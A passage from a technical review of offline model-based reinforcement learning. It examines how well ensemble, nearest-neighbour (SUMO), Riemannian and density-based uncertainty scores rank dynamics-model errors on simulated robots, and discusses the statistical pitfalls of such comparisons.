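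MuJoCo also keeps some internal values that the dataset lacks, including the previous step's accelerations, which it uses to speed up contact calculations. According to MuJoCo's documentation, these values have a negligible effect on the physics, but small differences can grow exponentially over many steps. This is another reason to compare one step at a time.

### Squared error as ground truth

The distance between two states is a natural measure of error, but an agent ultimately cares about return. Lu and colleagues justify their choice with an argument from Yu and colleagues that links the two. Let $V(s')$ be the true return that a policy earns from state $s'$ onwards, and let $\hat T$ and $T$ be the predicted and true distributions of the next state. The gap between a policy's return in the model and its return in reality depends only on the discounted sum, along the imagined path, of

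$$G(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T(s,a)}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}[V(s')]$$

This is the change in expected future return when the model's prediction replaces the real outcome. Nobody can compute it without knowing $V$. But if $V$ changes by at most $L_v$ per unit of distance, then

$$|G(s,a)|\le L_v\,W_1\big(\hat T(s,a),T(s,a)\big)$$

where $W_1$ is the 1-Wasserstein distance. If one pictures each distribution as a pile of sand, $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other. MuJoCo is deterministic, so the true distribution is a single point. If the model also predicts a single point, all the sand travels straight from one to the other, and $W_1$ is simply $\lVert\hat s'-s'\rVert$. Unlike the distance in the GORMPO assumption, this one grows with the size of the miss.

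The argument supports using the length of the error rather than its square, but the choice doesn't affect rank correlation because squaring positive numbers keeps their order. Yu and colleagues call the assumption about $V$ generally impossible to verify in offline learning, and it is false for the hopper at the tilt limit, where the value jumps.

The learned models don't predict single points either. Each one outputs a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. If the researcher takes the mean as the prediction, the squared distance to the truth is $\lVert\mu-s'\rVert^2$. If the researcher draws a random sample from the Gaussian, as model rollouts often do, the expected squared distance is

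$$\lVert\mu-s'\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$$

where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of the predicted variances. An ensemble score that contains $\Sigma$ would then correlate with the error partly because $\Sigma$ is in both. Single-model scores based on distance have no such advantage.

Noise in the real dynamics causes a similar problem. Suppose the robot's next state is $f(s,a)+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random with a mean of zero. For a fixed prediction $\hat s'$, the expected squared error is

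$$\lVert\hat s'-f(s,a)\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2$$

Only the first term comes from errors in the model. On loose gravel, where the foot's velocity varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, even a perfect model has an average squared error of 0.09. On an unfamiliar smooth floor, a model that is always wrong by 0.2 has a squared error of 0.04. Squared error is higher on the gravel, so a score that correctly flags the unfamiliar floor is rated lower.

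When errors are random, even a perfect score predicts only their average size, so its correlation with them stays below 1, as *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, a comparison of uncertainty measures on chemical data, points out. For example, suppose that the errors are one-dimensional and Gaussian, that the score equals their standard deviation $\sigma$ exactly, and that $\log\sigma$ is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The logarithms of the score and the error's size have a linear correlation of only 0.67. In a noisy simulator, a researcher could remove most of this randomness by replaying the same state and action many times and comparing the model's prediction with the average outcome. A physical robot can't be returned to exactly the same state, so the noise remains in hardware data.

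One could instead measure how improbable the true next state is under the model. Lu and colleagues tried this in Transfer, and the rank correlation for the ensemble's standard deviation rose from 0.82 to 0.93 on HalfCheetah and from 0.79 to 0.89 on the hopper. The improvement is probably somewhat artificial. For a Gaussian prediction in one dimension, the negative log-likelihood is

$$\frac{(s'-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma+\text{constant}$$

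The predicted $\sigma$ appears in both this formula and the score. If $\sigma$ is well calibrated, the first term averages about one half everywhere, so most of the systematic variation comes from $\log\sigma$.

### The units of the state

Squared error sums quantities with different units, so raw velocities tend to dominate it, just as they dominate Euclidean distance. Suppose the model's prediction of the torso's tilt is off by 0.1 radians at one transition, which is half the tilt that ends the episode. At another transition, its prediction of the foot's angular velocity is off by 0.5 radians per second. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, so the foot error counts 25 times as much.

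A common remedy is to divide each part of the state by its standard deviation in the dataset. If the standard deviation is 0.05 for tilt and 5 for foot velocity, the errors become 2 and 0.1 standard deviations, with squares of 4 and 0.01. The tilt error now counts 400 times as much as the velocity error, which reverses the ranking.

Neither raw units nor scaling by standard deviations is correct in general. Dividing by standard deviations can give too much weight to a quantity that hardly varies in the data, even when it has little effect on the task. The choice of scaling can also favour one score over another, since a distance score in raw units tends to agree better with an error in raw units. A comparison between scores is therefore more convincing if it holds under both scalings.

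### Spearman and Pearson correlation

With a score $u_i$ and an error $e_i$ for each of $n$ transitions, the Pearson correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(u_i-\bar u)(e_i-\bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(u_i-\bar u)^2\;\sum_i(e_i-\bar e)^2}}$$

where $\bar u$ and $\bar e$ are the averages. It is 1 if all the points lie on a rising straight line. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so that the smallest value becomes 1, the next becomes 2, and so on. If there are no ties and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of transition $i$, it simplifies to

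$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Take five transitions, the last of which is a fall that the model failed to predict. Two invented scores, X and Y, try to rank them:

| Transition | True error (rank) | Score X (rank) | Score Y (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 (1) | 1 (1) | 4 (4) |
| 2 | 0.3 (3) | 2 (2) | 2 (2) |
| 3 | 0.2 (2) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) |
| 4 | 0.4 (4) | 4 (4) | 1 (1) |
| 5 | 9.0 (5) | 5 (5) | 20 (5) |

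Score X ranks the transitions correctly except that it swaps 2 and 3. Its squared rank differences sum to 2, so $\rho=1-12/120=0.9$. Its Pearson correlation is only 0.72, because X rises in even steps while the error jumps at the end. Score Y ranks the first four transitions in reverse order. Its squared rank differences sum to 20, so $\rho$ is 0, yet its Pearson correlation is 0.99 because the one huge error dominates the calculation. Taking logarithms of the errors raises X's Pearson correlation to 0.85 and leaves its Spearman correlation at 0.9.

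Lu and colleagues consider rank correlation the better guide because it is robust to outliers and unaffected by the shape of a score's distribution. They also point out that the quantity of real interest, $|G|$, may not be proportional to squared error, so there is little reason to favor a score for being linearly related to squared error. Neither rank nor Pearson correlation depends on the scale of the score, which algorithms such as MOPO adjust anyway by multiplying the score by a constant. Lu and colleagues still report Pearson correlations to indicate how the shapes of the scores differ.

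A stopping rule with a single threshold also depends only on the order of the scores, which is another reason to use ranks. But Spearman's $\rho$ gives as much weight to sorting the harmless transitions as to picking out the dangerous ones. In the example, X and Y have rank correlations of 0.9 and 0, yet both are highest at the fall, so the right threshold would catch it with either score.

$\rho$ can be converted into the share of random pairs in which the transition with the higher score also has the larger error. If some order-preserving rescaling would make score and error jointly Gaussian, this share is about 81 per cent for $\rho=0.82$ and about 72 per cent for $\rho=0.61$, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

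### The ensemble baseline

Lu and colleagues compared six ensemble scores. Max aleatoric, the score in MOPO, is the largest noise variance that any member predicts. Max pairwise difference is the largest distance between two members' predicted means. The ensemble variance combines both kinds of information. For a single part of the state, with $N$ members that predict means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$, it is

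$$\frac1N\sum_i\left(\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2\right)-\bar\mu^2$$

which equals the average predicted noise plus the spread of the means around their average $\bar\mu$. The ensemble standard deviation is its square root.

The remaining two scores use likelihoods. Log-likelihood variance takes a next state sampled from one member and measures how much its log-probability varies across the members. Leave-one-out KL measures how far one member's predicted distribution is from the combined distribution of the others.

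The table gives the average rank correlation of each score with mean squared error, with the Pearson correlation in brackets.

| Ensemble score | HalfCheetah, Transfer | HalfCheetah, True Model-Based | Hopper, Transfer | Hopper, True Model-Based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max aleatoric | 0.78 (0.55) | 0.58 (0.42) | 0.71 (0.41) | 0.73 (0.48) |
| Max pairwise difference | 0.79 (0.62) | 0.58 (0.52) | 0.77 (0.57) | 0.75 (0.55) |
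| Standard deviation | 0.82 (0.64) | 0.61 (0.52) | 0.79 (0.56) | 0.79 (0.55) |
| Variance | 0.82 (0.67) | 0.60 (0.49) | 0.79 (0.59) | 0.77 (0.55) |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 (0.14) | 0.04 (0.07) | 0.36 (0.12) | 0.50 (0.16) |
| Leave-one-out KL | 0.03 (0.11) | −0.02 (0.06) | 0.11 (0.08) | 0.22 (0.10) |

The standard deviation has the best rank correlation in every column, tied with the variance in Transfer. On HalfCheetah, its correlation falls from 0.82 in Transfer to 0.61 in True Model-Based, and those of the other three strong scores fall by about as much. Lu and colleagues conclude that researchers still need scores that detect the errors that arise when a policy trains inside a model. But on the hopper, the standard deviation's correlation is 0.79 in both tests, so exploitation doesn't always make errors harder to rank.

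The likelihood-based scores are far weaker. Lu and colleagues suggest that log-likelihood variance does poorly because likelihoods are known to be very sensitive, and that leave-one-out KL was meant for online learning with much less data. The Gaussian formula shows why likelihoods are sensitive. If a prediction is 0.05 away from the sampled state, the squared term in the log-likelihood is 0.125 when the member's predicted standard deviation is 0.1, but 12.5 when it is 0.01. A harmless disagreement in a well-known region, where the members predict very little noise, can produce a higher score than a serious disagreement elsewhere.

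Each figure is an average over datasets, and the researchers repeated the tests with 12 random seeds. For the four strong scores, the standard deviation across seeds is at most 0.03. This does not include variation between datasets, which could be considerably larger. Adding models to the ensemble could raise or lower the correlation, depending on the robot, the data and the score, and sometimes it raised $\rho$ while lowering $r$.

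Lu and colleagues used the first version of the D4RL datasets, whose hopper data include more low-return runs than the later version, which Qiao and colleagues used. Small differences between the two papers' correlations therefore mean little.

### Pooling the steps of a rollout

In True Model-Based, Lu and colleagues found that the model's median error and median distance from the data, taken over 30,000 rollouts, tended to grow as a rollout went on for every dataset except HalfCheetah medium-expert. They believe the policy failed to exploit the model there. If a researcher pools all the steps, any score that rises with time will correlate with error, even if it doesn't separate good predictions from bad ones at the same step.

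Suppose three transitions at step 1 have scores of 1, 2 and 3 and errors of 3, 2 and 1. Three more at step 50 have scores of 11, 12 and 13 and errors of 13, 12 and 11. Within each step, the scores rank the errors in reverse order, so $\rho=-1$. Pooled together, the six transitions have $\rho=0.54$. This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population reverses within its subgroups. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) argues that the paradox is more common than people think, and most likely when someone draws conclusions about one level from data about another.

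The pooled figure has some use, because an agent deciding when to abandon a rollout benefits from a score that rises as the model gets worse. But a step counter would also provide this, without any uncertainty estimate. A fair test would therefore include the step number as a competing score, or compute $\rho$ separately at each step and average the results. Within individual rollouts, Lu and colleagues found that errors tend to come in spikes from which the rollout can recover. A useful score should rise and fall with those spikes, which a step counter would track poorly.

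### Dependence between steps

Two successive states of the hopper are 0.008 seconds apart and almost identical, so 10,000 transitions contain much less information than 10,000 independent ones. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, explain that this kind of dependence biases the usual standard error of a correlation. A simple correction, which *A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall* applies to weather data, replaces the number of observations $n$ with an effective number

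$$N_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-r_1r_2}{1+r_1r_2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the correlations of each series with itself one step later. If both are 0.95, then 10,000 transitions are worth about 510 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 4.4 times as wide as the naive calculation suggests. The formula assumes that the series behave the same way throughout, which rollouts don't, so this is only a rough guide.

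Dependence among points from the same rollout mostly affects the precision of a correlation, not its expected size. It matters when two scores have similar correlations, such as 0.79 and 0.77, and one is judged better. Averaging each rollout to a single point would remove the dependence, but *Repeated Measures Correlation* warns that such averages can mislead. For a stopping rule, averaging would also discard the variation within a rollout, which the rule needs. A better option is to resample whole rollouts at random, recompute the correlation each time, and see how much it varies.

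### A restricted range of states

A correlation also depends on how varied the transitions are. Even a crude score will put most transitions in the right order if they range from ordinary hops to wild tumbling. The same score will have a lower correlation on ordinary hops alone, because there it has to separate small errors from slightly larger ones.

For a linear relation with even scatter, there is a formula for the effect. If the full set has correlation $r$, and a narrower selection has scores whose standard deviation is $k$ times the original, the correlation in the selection is

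$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+k^2r^2}}$$

With $r=0.82$ and $k=0.5$, the formula gives 0.58. Halving the spread of the scores could therefore lower the correlation about as much as it falls on HalfCheetah between Transfer and True Model-Based. The formula applies to Pearson correlation, so the comparison with rank correlations is rough. Still, the lower correlation alone is weak evidence that exploited errors are harder to rank. To separate the two explanations, one could match transitions from both tests so that their scores have the same spread, then compare the correlations again.

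The effect can also favour a score. A few imagined states with absurd velocities widen the range and make the relation look stronger, because their errors are huge and they are obviously far from the data. Rank correlation limits the influence of a few such states, but not of a large group.

An agent that halts whenever the score passes a threshold continues only in states with low scores. This restricts the range of scores, so the correlation among those states is likely to be weaker than the correlation across the whole test set. Researchers could report this weaker correlation by computing $\rho$ on only the transitions below a proposed threshold.

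## Do nearest-neighbour distances rank transitions by dynamics error?

Nearest-neighbour distances can rank transitions by dynamics error on simulated robots, and their best published correlations with that error are higher than those of two common ensemble scores. Most of the evidence comes from SUMO, the distance score of Qiao and colleagues. But SUMO's higher correlations depend on including the predicted next state in the distance, so the score reflects the prediction itself as well as how unfamiliar the input is.

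### SUMO's correlations

SUMO joins the state, the action and the predicted next state into one vector, then finds the nearest such vector in the dataset. For a state $s$ and action $a$ with predicted next state $\hat s'$, the score is

$$u=\log\Big(\min_i\lVert(s,a,\hat s')-(s_i,a_i,s_i')\rVert+1\Big)$$

For the hopper, each vector has 25 numbers: 11 for the state, 3 for the action and 11 for the next state. The logarithm affects the Pearson correlation but not the rank correlation.

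Qiao and colleagues tested SUMO on 15 D4RL datasets using Lu and colleagues' replay method. For each dataset, they compared the scores with the true one-step errors on 10,000 imagined transitions. The table gives the rank correlations, averaged over five runs, for SUMO and two ensemble scores. Max aleatoric is the largest variance that any ensemble member predicts, and max pairwise difference is the largest gap between two members' predictions.

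| Dataset | SUMO | Max aleatoric | Max pairwise difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | **0.84** | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | **0.82** | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| HalfCheetah medium | **0.84** | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | **0.88** | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 0.76 | **0.79** | 0.69 |
| Hopper random | 0.82 | 0.76 | **0.85** |
| Hopper medium-replay | **0.87** | 0.73 | 0.79 |
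| Hopper medium | **0.86** | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 0.75 | 0.71 | **0.78** |
| Hopper expert | **0.86** | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Walker2d random | 0.73 | **0.75** | 0.71 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | **0.88** | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Walker2d medium | **0.82** | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | **0.84** | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Walker2d expert | **0.83** | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Mean | **0.83** | 0.70 | 0.71 |

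SUMO has the highest rank correlation on 11 of the 15 datasets, with leads of 0.08 to 0.22. An ensemble score leads by 0.02 or 0.03 on the other four: HalfCheetah expert, Hopper random, Hopper medium-expert and Walker2d random. Qiao and colleagues don't report how much the correlations varied between runs. If SUMO's correlations varied as little as those of the strong ensemble scores in the tests by Lu and colleagues, chance could explain its four losses but not most of its wins.

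SUMO's rank correlation of 0.83 means that it puts about 82 per cent of random pairs of transitions in the right order, under the Gaussian conversion used earlier for ensemble scores. The two ensemble scores put about 75 and 76 per cent in the right order. SUMO's average Pearson correlation is also higher, at 0.76 against 0.63 and 0.64.

The choice of neighbour hardly affects the correlation. On six of the datasets, the mean rank correlation was 0.83 with the nearest neighbour, 0.82 with the fifth nearest and 0.81 with the tenth. Qiao and colleagues also tried Manhattan distance and cosine similarity in place of Euclidean distance, but they compared these only by the returns of the trained agents, so it's unclear whether either would rank errors better.

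### What the predicted next state adds

Qiao and colleagues repeated the test with parts of the vector removed, on the medium and medium-expert datasets for all three robots. Without the predicted next state, the mean rank correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.63. On the same six datasets, the two ensemble scores, max aleatoric and max pairwise difference, average 0.69 and 0.70. Distance on state and action alone therefore ranks errors worse on average than either ensemble score, and worse than both on every dataset except Walker2d medium-expert.

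The likely reason for the drop is that SUMO's full distance partly contains the error it is supposed to predict. Write $x=(s,a)$ for the query and $x_i=(s_i,a_i)$ for the recorded pair that SUMO picks as the neighbour. Let $d$ be the distance between $x$ and $x_i$, and let $b$ be the distance between the predicted next state $\hat s'$ and the recorded one $s_i'$. SUMO's distance, before the logarithm, is then

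$$D=\sqrt{d^2+b^2}$$

The simulator has almost no noise, so the recorded next state is $f(x_i)$, where $f$ is the true dynamics. The gap between the two next states splits into two parts:

$$\hat s'-s_i'=\big[\hat s'-f(x)\big]+\big[f(x)-f(x_i)\big]$$

The first bracket is the model's error at the query. The second is the true difference between the two outcomes, which is small if the neighbour is close and the dynamics are smooth. In that case $b$ is roughly the size of the error.

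Suppose the hopper is in an ordinary mid-hop state, 0.1 units from its neighbour. If the model predicts the next state correctly, $b$ might also be about 0.1, which would make $D$ about 0.14. If the model gets the foot's velocity wrong by 2 units, $b$ and $D$ are both about 2. A distance on state and action alone would be 0.1 in both cases.

The predicted next state also leads to a better bound. If the true dynamics have slope at most $L_f$, the error $e$ satisfies

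$$e\;\le\;b+L_f\,d\;\le\;\sqrt{1+L_f^2}\;D$$

This bound compares the prediction with a recorded outcome, so unlike the earlier Lipschitz bound for distance, it doesn't require the model to be accurate at the neighbour. This helps in the earlier example, where a network that is too small averages hard and soft landings together. At a recorded landing, the distance on state and action is zero, but SUMO's distance will usually be well above zero because the averaged prediction matches neither kind of landing.

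The bound is still of little use at contacts, where $L_f$ is very large. Suppose the neighbour's foot touched the ground during the time step and the query's foot does not. If the model wrongly predicts a landing, its prediction will nearly match the neighbour's transition, and SUMO will give a low score to a large error.

The theory in the SUMO paper doesn't separate these effects. Qiao and colleagues set out to estimate how improbable the predicted next state is, given the state and action. But a nearest-neighbour distance on the joined vector estimates the density of all three together, and

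$$-\log p(s,a,\hat s')=-\log p(s,a)-\log p(\hat s'\mid s,a)$$

The first term on the right is high for an unfamiliar input, even if the prediction is correct, while an implausible prediction raises the second term even when the input is familiar. The fall from 0.83 to 0.63 suggests that the second term accounts for much of SUMO's success.

An agent with a dynamics model can legitimately use the full score, because it has the predicted next state before it acts. If an agent has only a policy and a value network, it has no predicted next state to include, so the correlation of 0.63 is a better guide than 0.83 to how well a plain distance would do.

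The ensemble scores may also have been at a disadvantage in the correlation test. In the training algorithm that Qiao and colleagues describe, each imagined step picks a random ensemble member and samples the next state from its Gaussian. If their test did the same, some of the error came from the sampling. Suppose the members agree on the right answer, but two samples from the same state and action land 0.02 and 0.3 away from it. Both ensemble scores depend only on the state and action, so neither changes between the two samples, while SUMO's distance would usually be larger for the second. Detecting bad samples helps to filter imagined data, but it doesn't help to find the regions that the model has learned poorly.

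Qiao and colleagues tested SUMO on predictions from seven networks, which they trained to make the predictions more accurate. SUMO still counts as a single-model score because it doesn't compare the networks' outputs. An agent with only one network would probably make larger errors, and nobody has shown that SUMO would rank those errors equally well.

When Qiao and colleagues kept the next state and left out the action, the mean correlation fell even further, to 0.56. This may be because the dataset often contains a similar state that led to the predicted next state under a different action. The prediction is then close to the data even though it is wrong for the action the robot took. But the hopper's action makes up only 3 of the 25 numbers, each between −1 and 1, while the velocities can range from −10 to 10. The action should therefore have a modest effect on Euclidean distance, which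 makes the result hard to explain, so these figures deserve an independent check.

### Wrong near the data, right far from it

Lu and colleagues used a model trained on the medium-expert data to generate an imagined hopper trajectory. At each step, they plotted the true one-step error and the distance from the state-action pair to its nearest neighbour in the dataset. The error spiked in one part of the trajectory even though the transitions there closely resembled the training data. In another part, the predictions were accurate although the state-action pairs were unlike the training data.

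Theory predicts both kinds of mismatch, but Lu and colleagues don't identify the cause of either. They suggest that training inside a learned model may work partly because accurate predictions in unfamiliar states let a policy practise in situations that the dataset lacks.

They also noticed that periods of large distance tended to follow spikes in the error. This makes sense, because a wrong prediction becomes the next imagined state. The distance on state and action is still small when the model makes the mistake, and rises only at the next step. The following invented example shows the effect:

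| Step | True error | Distance on state and action | SUMO's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9: ordinary hop | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 10: wrong prediction | 2 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 11: accurate, but now far from the data | 0.1 | 2 | 2.8 |

The distance on state and action doesn't distinguish step 10, where the model makes its error, from step 9, and it flags step 11 instead. SUMO detects the error at step 10 because its vector includes the incorrectly predicted next state. However, it still gives step 11 the highest score, although the model is accurate there.

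A single trajectory can't show how common these mismatches are. Lu and colleagues provide broader evidence from the hopper and HalfCheetah datasets, where they used ensemble scores to detect transitions with high true error or a large distance from the data. The ensemble standard deviation was higher for a transition in the top tenth by true error than for one outside it 90 per cent of the time. When they defined the top tenth by distance instead, the figure was 79 per cent. If the two top tenths contained the same transitions, the figures would be equal.

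In SUMO's results, Hopper medium-expert is also the dataset where the predicted next state helps least, raising the correlation from 0.69 to 0.75. Max pairwise difference does better there, at 0.78. It may be a coincidence that the same dataset stands out in both papers, since the two groups used different versions of it and trained different policies.

### The missing baseline

Qiao and colleagues compared SUMO with three ensemble scores: max aleatoric, max pairwise difference and leave-one-out KL. Leave-one-out KL did badly here too, with a mean of 0.14. Qiao and colleagues left out the ensemble standard deviation, which had the best rank correlation in the earlier replay test by Lu and colleagues.

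We can roughly estimate how the standard deviation would have done from Lu and colleagues' earlier test. In that test, it beat both max aleatoric and max pairwise difference by 0.03 on HalfCheetah, and by 0.06 and 0.04 respectively on the hopper. Adding these margins to Qiao and colleagues' averages for those two scores gives about 0.70 to 0.73 on HalfCheetah and 0.79 to 0.82 on the hopper. SUMO averages 0.83 on both robots, so it would probably keep its lead on HalfCheetah, but its lead on the hopper could shrink to between 0.02 and 0.04. We can't make the same estimate for Walker2d, where SUMO's lead over the better of the two ensemble scores is largest, at 0.14, because Lu and colleagues didn't run the correlation test there.

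The units may also favour SUMO, because its distance and the true error are both Euclidean lengths that include the next state. Qiao and colleagues report correlations for only one definition of error, so it isn't known whether SUMO would keep its lead if each part of the state were divided by its standard deviation.

### Pooled steps

Qiao and colleagues also pooled all 100 steps of each rollout, and they chose long rollouts to include worse transitions. Distance and error both tend to grow with time, so some of the 0.83 correlation may only reflect how late each step comes in the rollout. The paper doesn't compare SUMO with a step counter or report correlations among transitions at the same step.

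*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for an ensemble score. It reproduces the Robotic World Model, a learned dynamics model for robots, and tests the ensemble disagreement score from a follow-up paper. The follow-up said that the score closely follows the trend of the prediction error, but gave no number. In the reproduction, the correlation between the two was 0.61, and disagreement tracked error better than a step counter did at every forecast length of 8 steps or more. The correlation fell to 0.42 when both the rollout and the depth of the forecast were held constant, so differences between rollouts and between early and late steps accounted for only part of the original correlation.

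Another simple baseline, the size of the change the model predicts from one state to the next, did better than the step counter. Its correlation with error was 0.47 over 368-step forecasts. The reproduction had only 20 independent samples of that length, too few to show that disagreement was better than this baseline. On 70 samples of 100 steps, disagreement did better.

Predicted step size would be a useful baseline for SUMO too. The dynamics model probably makes larger errors when the robot moves fast. Fast transitions may also be farther from their nearest neighbours, because velocities dominate the raw distance and very fast movements are rare in the data. SUMO could then correlate well with error largely by tracking speed.

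*Perturb and Correct* (2026) groups its test data by how far they have shifted from the training data and computes the rank correlation between predicted variance and squared error within each group. For a standard ensemble on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.32 on familiar data and 0.09 on the most distant data. On HalfCheetah, it was 0.39 on familiar data, 0.61 after a small shift, −0.09 after a medium one and 0.10 after a large one. Some decline is expected, since each group covers a narrower range of errors than the whole set. Even so, the ensemble's variance barely ranked predictions by error on data far from the training set. The paper's own method, which forms an ensemble after training, had much higher correlations on Ant, but they also fell, from 0.72 to 0.31.

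Neither paper tested a distance score. SUMO might track error better far from the data, because its distance keeps growing and includes the prediction, but its correlation might also come largely from the difference between near and far transitions. Computing the correlation separately for each step and each range of distances would help settle this. No independent group appears to have replicated SUMO's correlations, with or without these controls.

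### Learned distances

A better distance would reflect how much each change affects what happens next. Two methods compute the distance with a neural network instead of using the raw distance, but only one of them uses the dynamics.

*DARL* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) passes each state-action pair through a random, untrained network with fewer than 10 outputs, then measures the distance to the nearest neighbours among those outputs. Because the network is untrained, it can't learn to discard information, which avoids one cause of feature collapse. The small number of outputs makes the search faster than in the original space, and spectral normalisation helps preserve distances.

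However, the hopper's state and action together have 14 numbers, and the network maps them to fewer than 10. Any continuous map of this kind gives some different inputs the same output, so the network can't preserve every distance. Like other networks designed to preserve distances, it also keeps the poor weighting of the raw inputs.

DARL provides no direct evidence about dynamics error, because it doesn't learn a dynamics model. It uses its score to lower the value estimates of unfamiliar actions, by discarding more of the highest predicted returns where the score is high. Zhang and colleagues also plot several scores on a small task with one state variable and one action variable, where DARL's score follows the distance to the data better than an ensemble does. The plots confirm that the score measures distance, but they don't show whether distance tracks error.

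Tennenholtz and Mannor build the dynamics into the distance. They train an encoder that turns a state and action into a point $z$ in a learned space, and a decoder $g$ that predicts the next state from that point. The distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them, where length means how much the decoder's output changes along the way:

$$d(z_1,z_2)=\inf_{\gamma}\int_0^1\left\lVert\frac{\partial g(\gamma(t))}{\partial t}\right\rVert dt$$

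Here $\gamma$ is a path from $z_1$ to $z_2$. The distance is called Riemannian, after the geometry of curved spaces. The decoder also predicts a variance, and changes in that variance along the path add to its length.

They illustrate the idea with a grid of four rooms. Two positions on opposite sides of a wall have similar coordinates, but an agent has to walk a long way to get from one to the other. The Riemannian distance reflected this walking distance much better than Euclidean distance in the learned space. For the hopper, two nearly identical states on either side of a foot contact should also end up far apart, if the decoder has learned that they lead to different next states. If it hasn't, the distance between them will be too small.

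Tennenholtz and Mannor evaluated the distance using returns and visualisations, but did not compare it with true error. They subtracted it from the reward during training. The resulting agents got higher returns than agents trained with Euclidean distance in the learned space on eight of nine D4RL datasets. On Walker2d medium, for example, the average return was 1,269, compared with 312. On Hopper medium-expert, the exception, it was 574, compared with 815. The gain was larger in simulated driving. The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 549 for the higher Walker2d figure.

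In an appendix to the SUMO paper, Qiao and colleagues compared the Riemannian distance with true dynamics error. They used the same replay test and six datasets as in their ablation, and also tested a score by Kim and Oh that estimates how often similar state-action pairs occur in the dataset. The table combines these results with the earlier ones.

| Score | Mean ρ over six datasets | Lowest to highest |
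|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance on state and next state | 0.56 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| Euclidean distance on state and action | 0.63 | 0.55 to 0.69 |
| Max aleatoric (ensemble) | 0.69 | 0.62 to 0.74 |
| Max pairwise difference (ensemble) | 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Riemannian distance on state and action | 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.83 |
| Estimated count of similar state-action pairs | 0.83 | 0.77 to 0.87 |
| SUMO: Euclidean distance on state, action and next state | 0.83 | 0.75 to 0.88 |

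The Riemannian distance and the count don't include the predicted next state in their comparison with the data, yet both rank errors much better than Euclidean distance on the same inputs. The weak result of 0.63 therefore seems to come mostly from using raw Euclidean distance, not from a general limit on how well familiarity with a state and action can predict error. A method can also reach a correlation of about 0.8 without using the prediction the way SUMO does.

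The Riemannian result does not strictly come from a single model, because Tennenholtz and Mannor average the metric over several decoders trained on resampled data. They also found it five times slower than using the decoder's own predicted variance, mostly because of the search for shortest paths. SUMO's search takes little time by comparison. With fast nearest-neighbour software, replacing MOPO's ensemble score with SUMO reduced the average training time from 7 hours 23 minutes to 6 hours 41 minutes. Qiao and colleagues still consider the computation needed to search larger datasets with more dimensions a major limitation, and suggest a distance-preserving random network like DARL's as a remedy. They haven't tested how much of the correlation would remain after that compression.

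## Do density estimates rank transitions by dynamics error?

Nobody appears to have compared the common density estimators with dynamics error measured in a simulator, so we don't know how well they rank transitions by that error. Researchers have tested whether density scores detect artificially altered data and whether agents that use them earn higher returns. A score can pass both tests without being higher where the dynamics model is wrong. Researchers have measured direct correlations with error only for closely related scores, such as estimated counts of similar transitions and the variance that a dynamics model predicts for its own output.

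### Five density estimators

Tumay and colleagues compared five estimators for GORMPO's density penalty, each applied to the predicted next state and the action, $x=(s',a)$.

Kernel density estimation (KDE) places a Gaussian bump $K_h$ of width $h$ on each of the $N$ training points and averages the bumps:

$$\hat p(x)=\frac1N\sum_i K_h(x-x_i)$$

The score ranks queries by nearest-neighbour distance when $h$ is very small and by distance from the mean of the data when $h$ is very large, even if that mean lies in an empty gap between two hopping gaits. Tumay and colleagues set $h$ to 1 and sum over only the 100 nearest neighbours.

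A variational autoencoder (VAE) uses one network to turn $x$ into a short code $z$, and another to rebuild $x$ from the code. It provides a lower limit on the log-density:

$$\log \hat p(x)\ge \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}\big[\log \hat p(x|z)\big]-D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is high when the second network rebuilds $x$ well. The second term subtracts a penalty when the distribution of codes for $x$, $q(z|x)$, is far from the standard Gaussian $p(z)$.

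A normalising flow learns an invertible map $f$ that turns the data into a standard Gaussian cloud with density $p_Z$. The log-density is then exact:

$$\log\hat p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The determinant corrects for stretching. If $f$ stretches an interval to ten times its length, the density there before the map is ten times the density after it. RealNVP, the flow in GORMPO, builds $f$ from layers whose determinants are easy to compute.

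A neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) replaces those layers with continuous motion. Points move from the Gaussian cloud at a learned velocity until they match the data, and an integral along each path measures how much the motion expands or compresses the surrounding space.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise by predicting the noise that training adds to the data in about 1,000 small steps. Adding up one term per step gives a lower limit on the log-density, but this is slow, so Tumay and colleagues use a subset of perhaps 20 to 50 steps.

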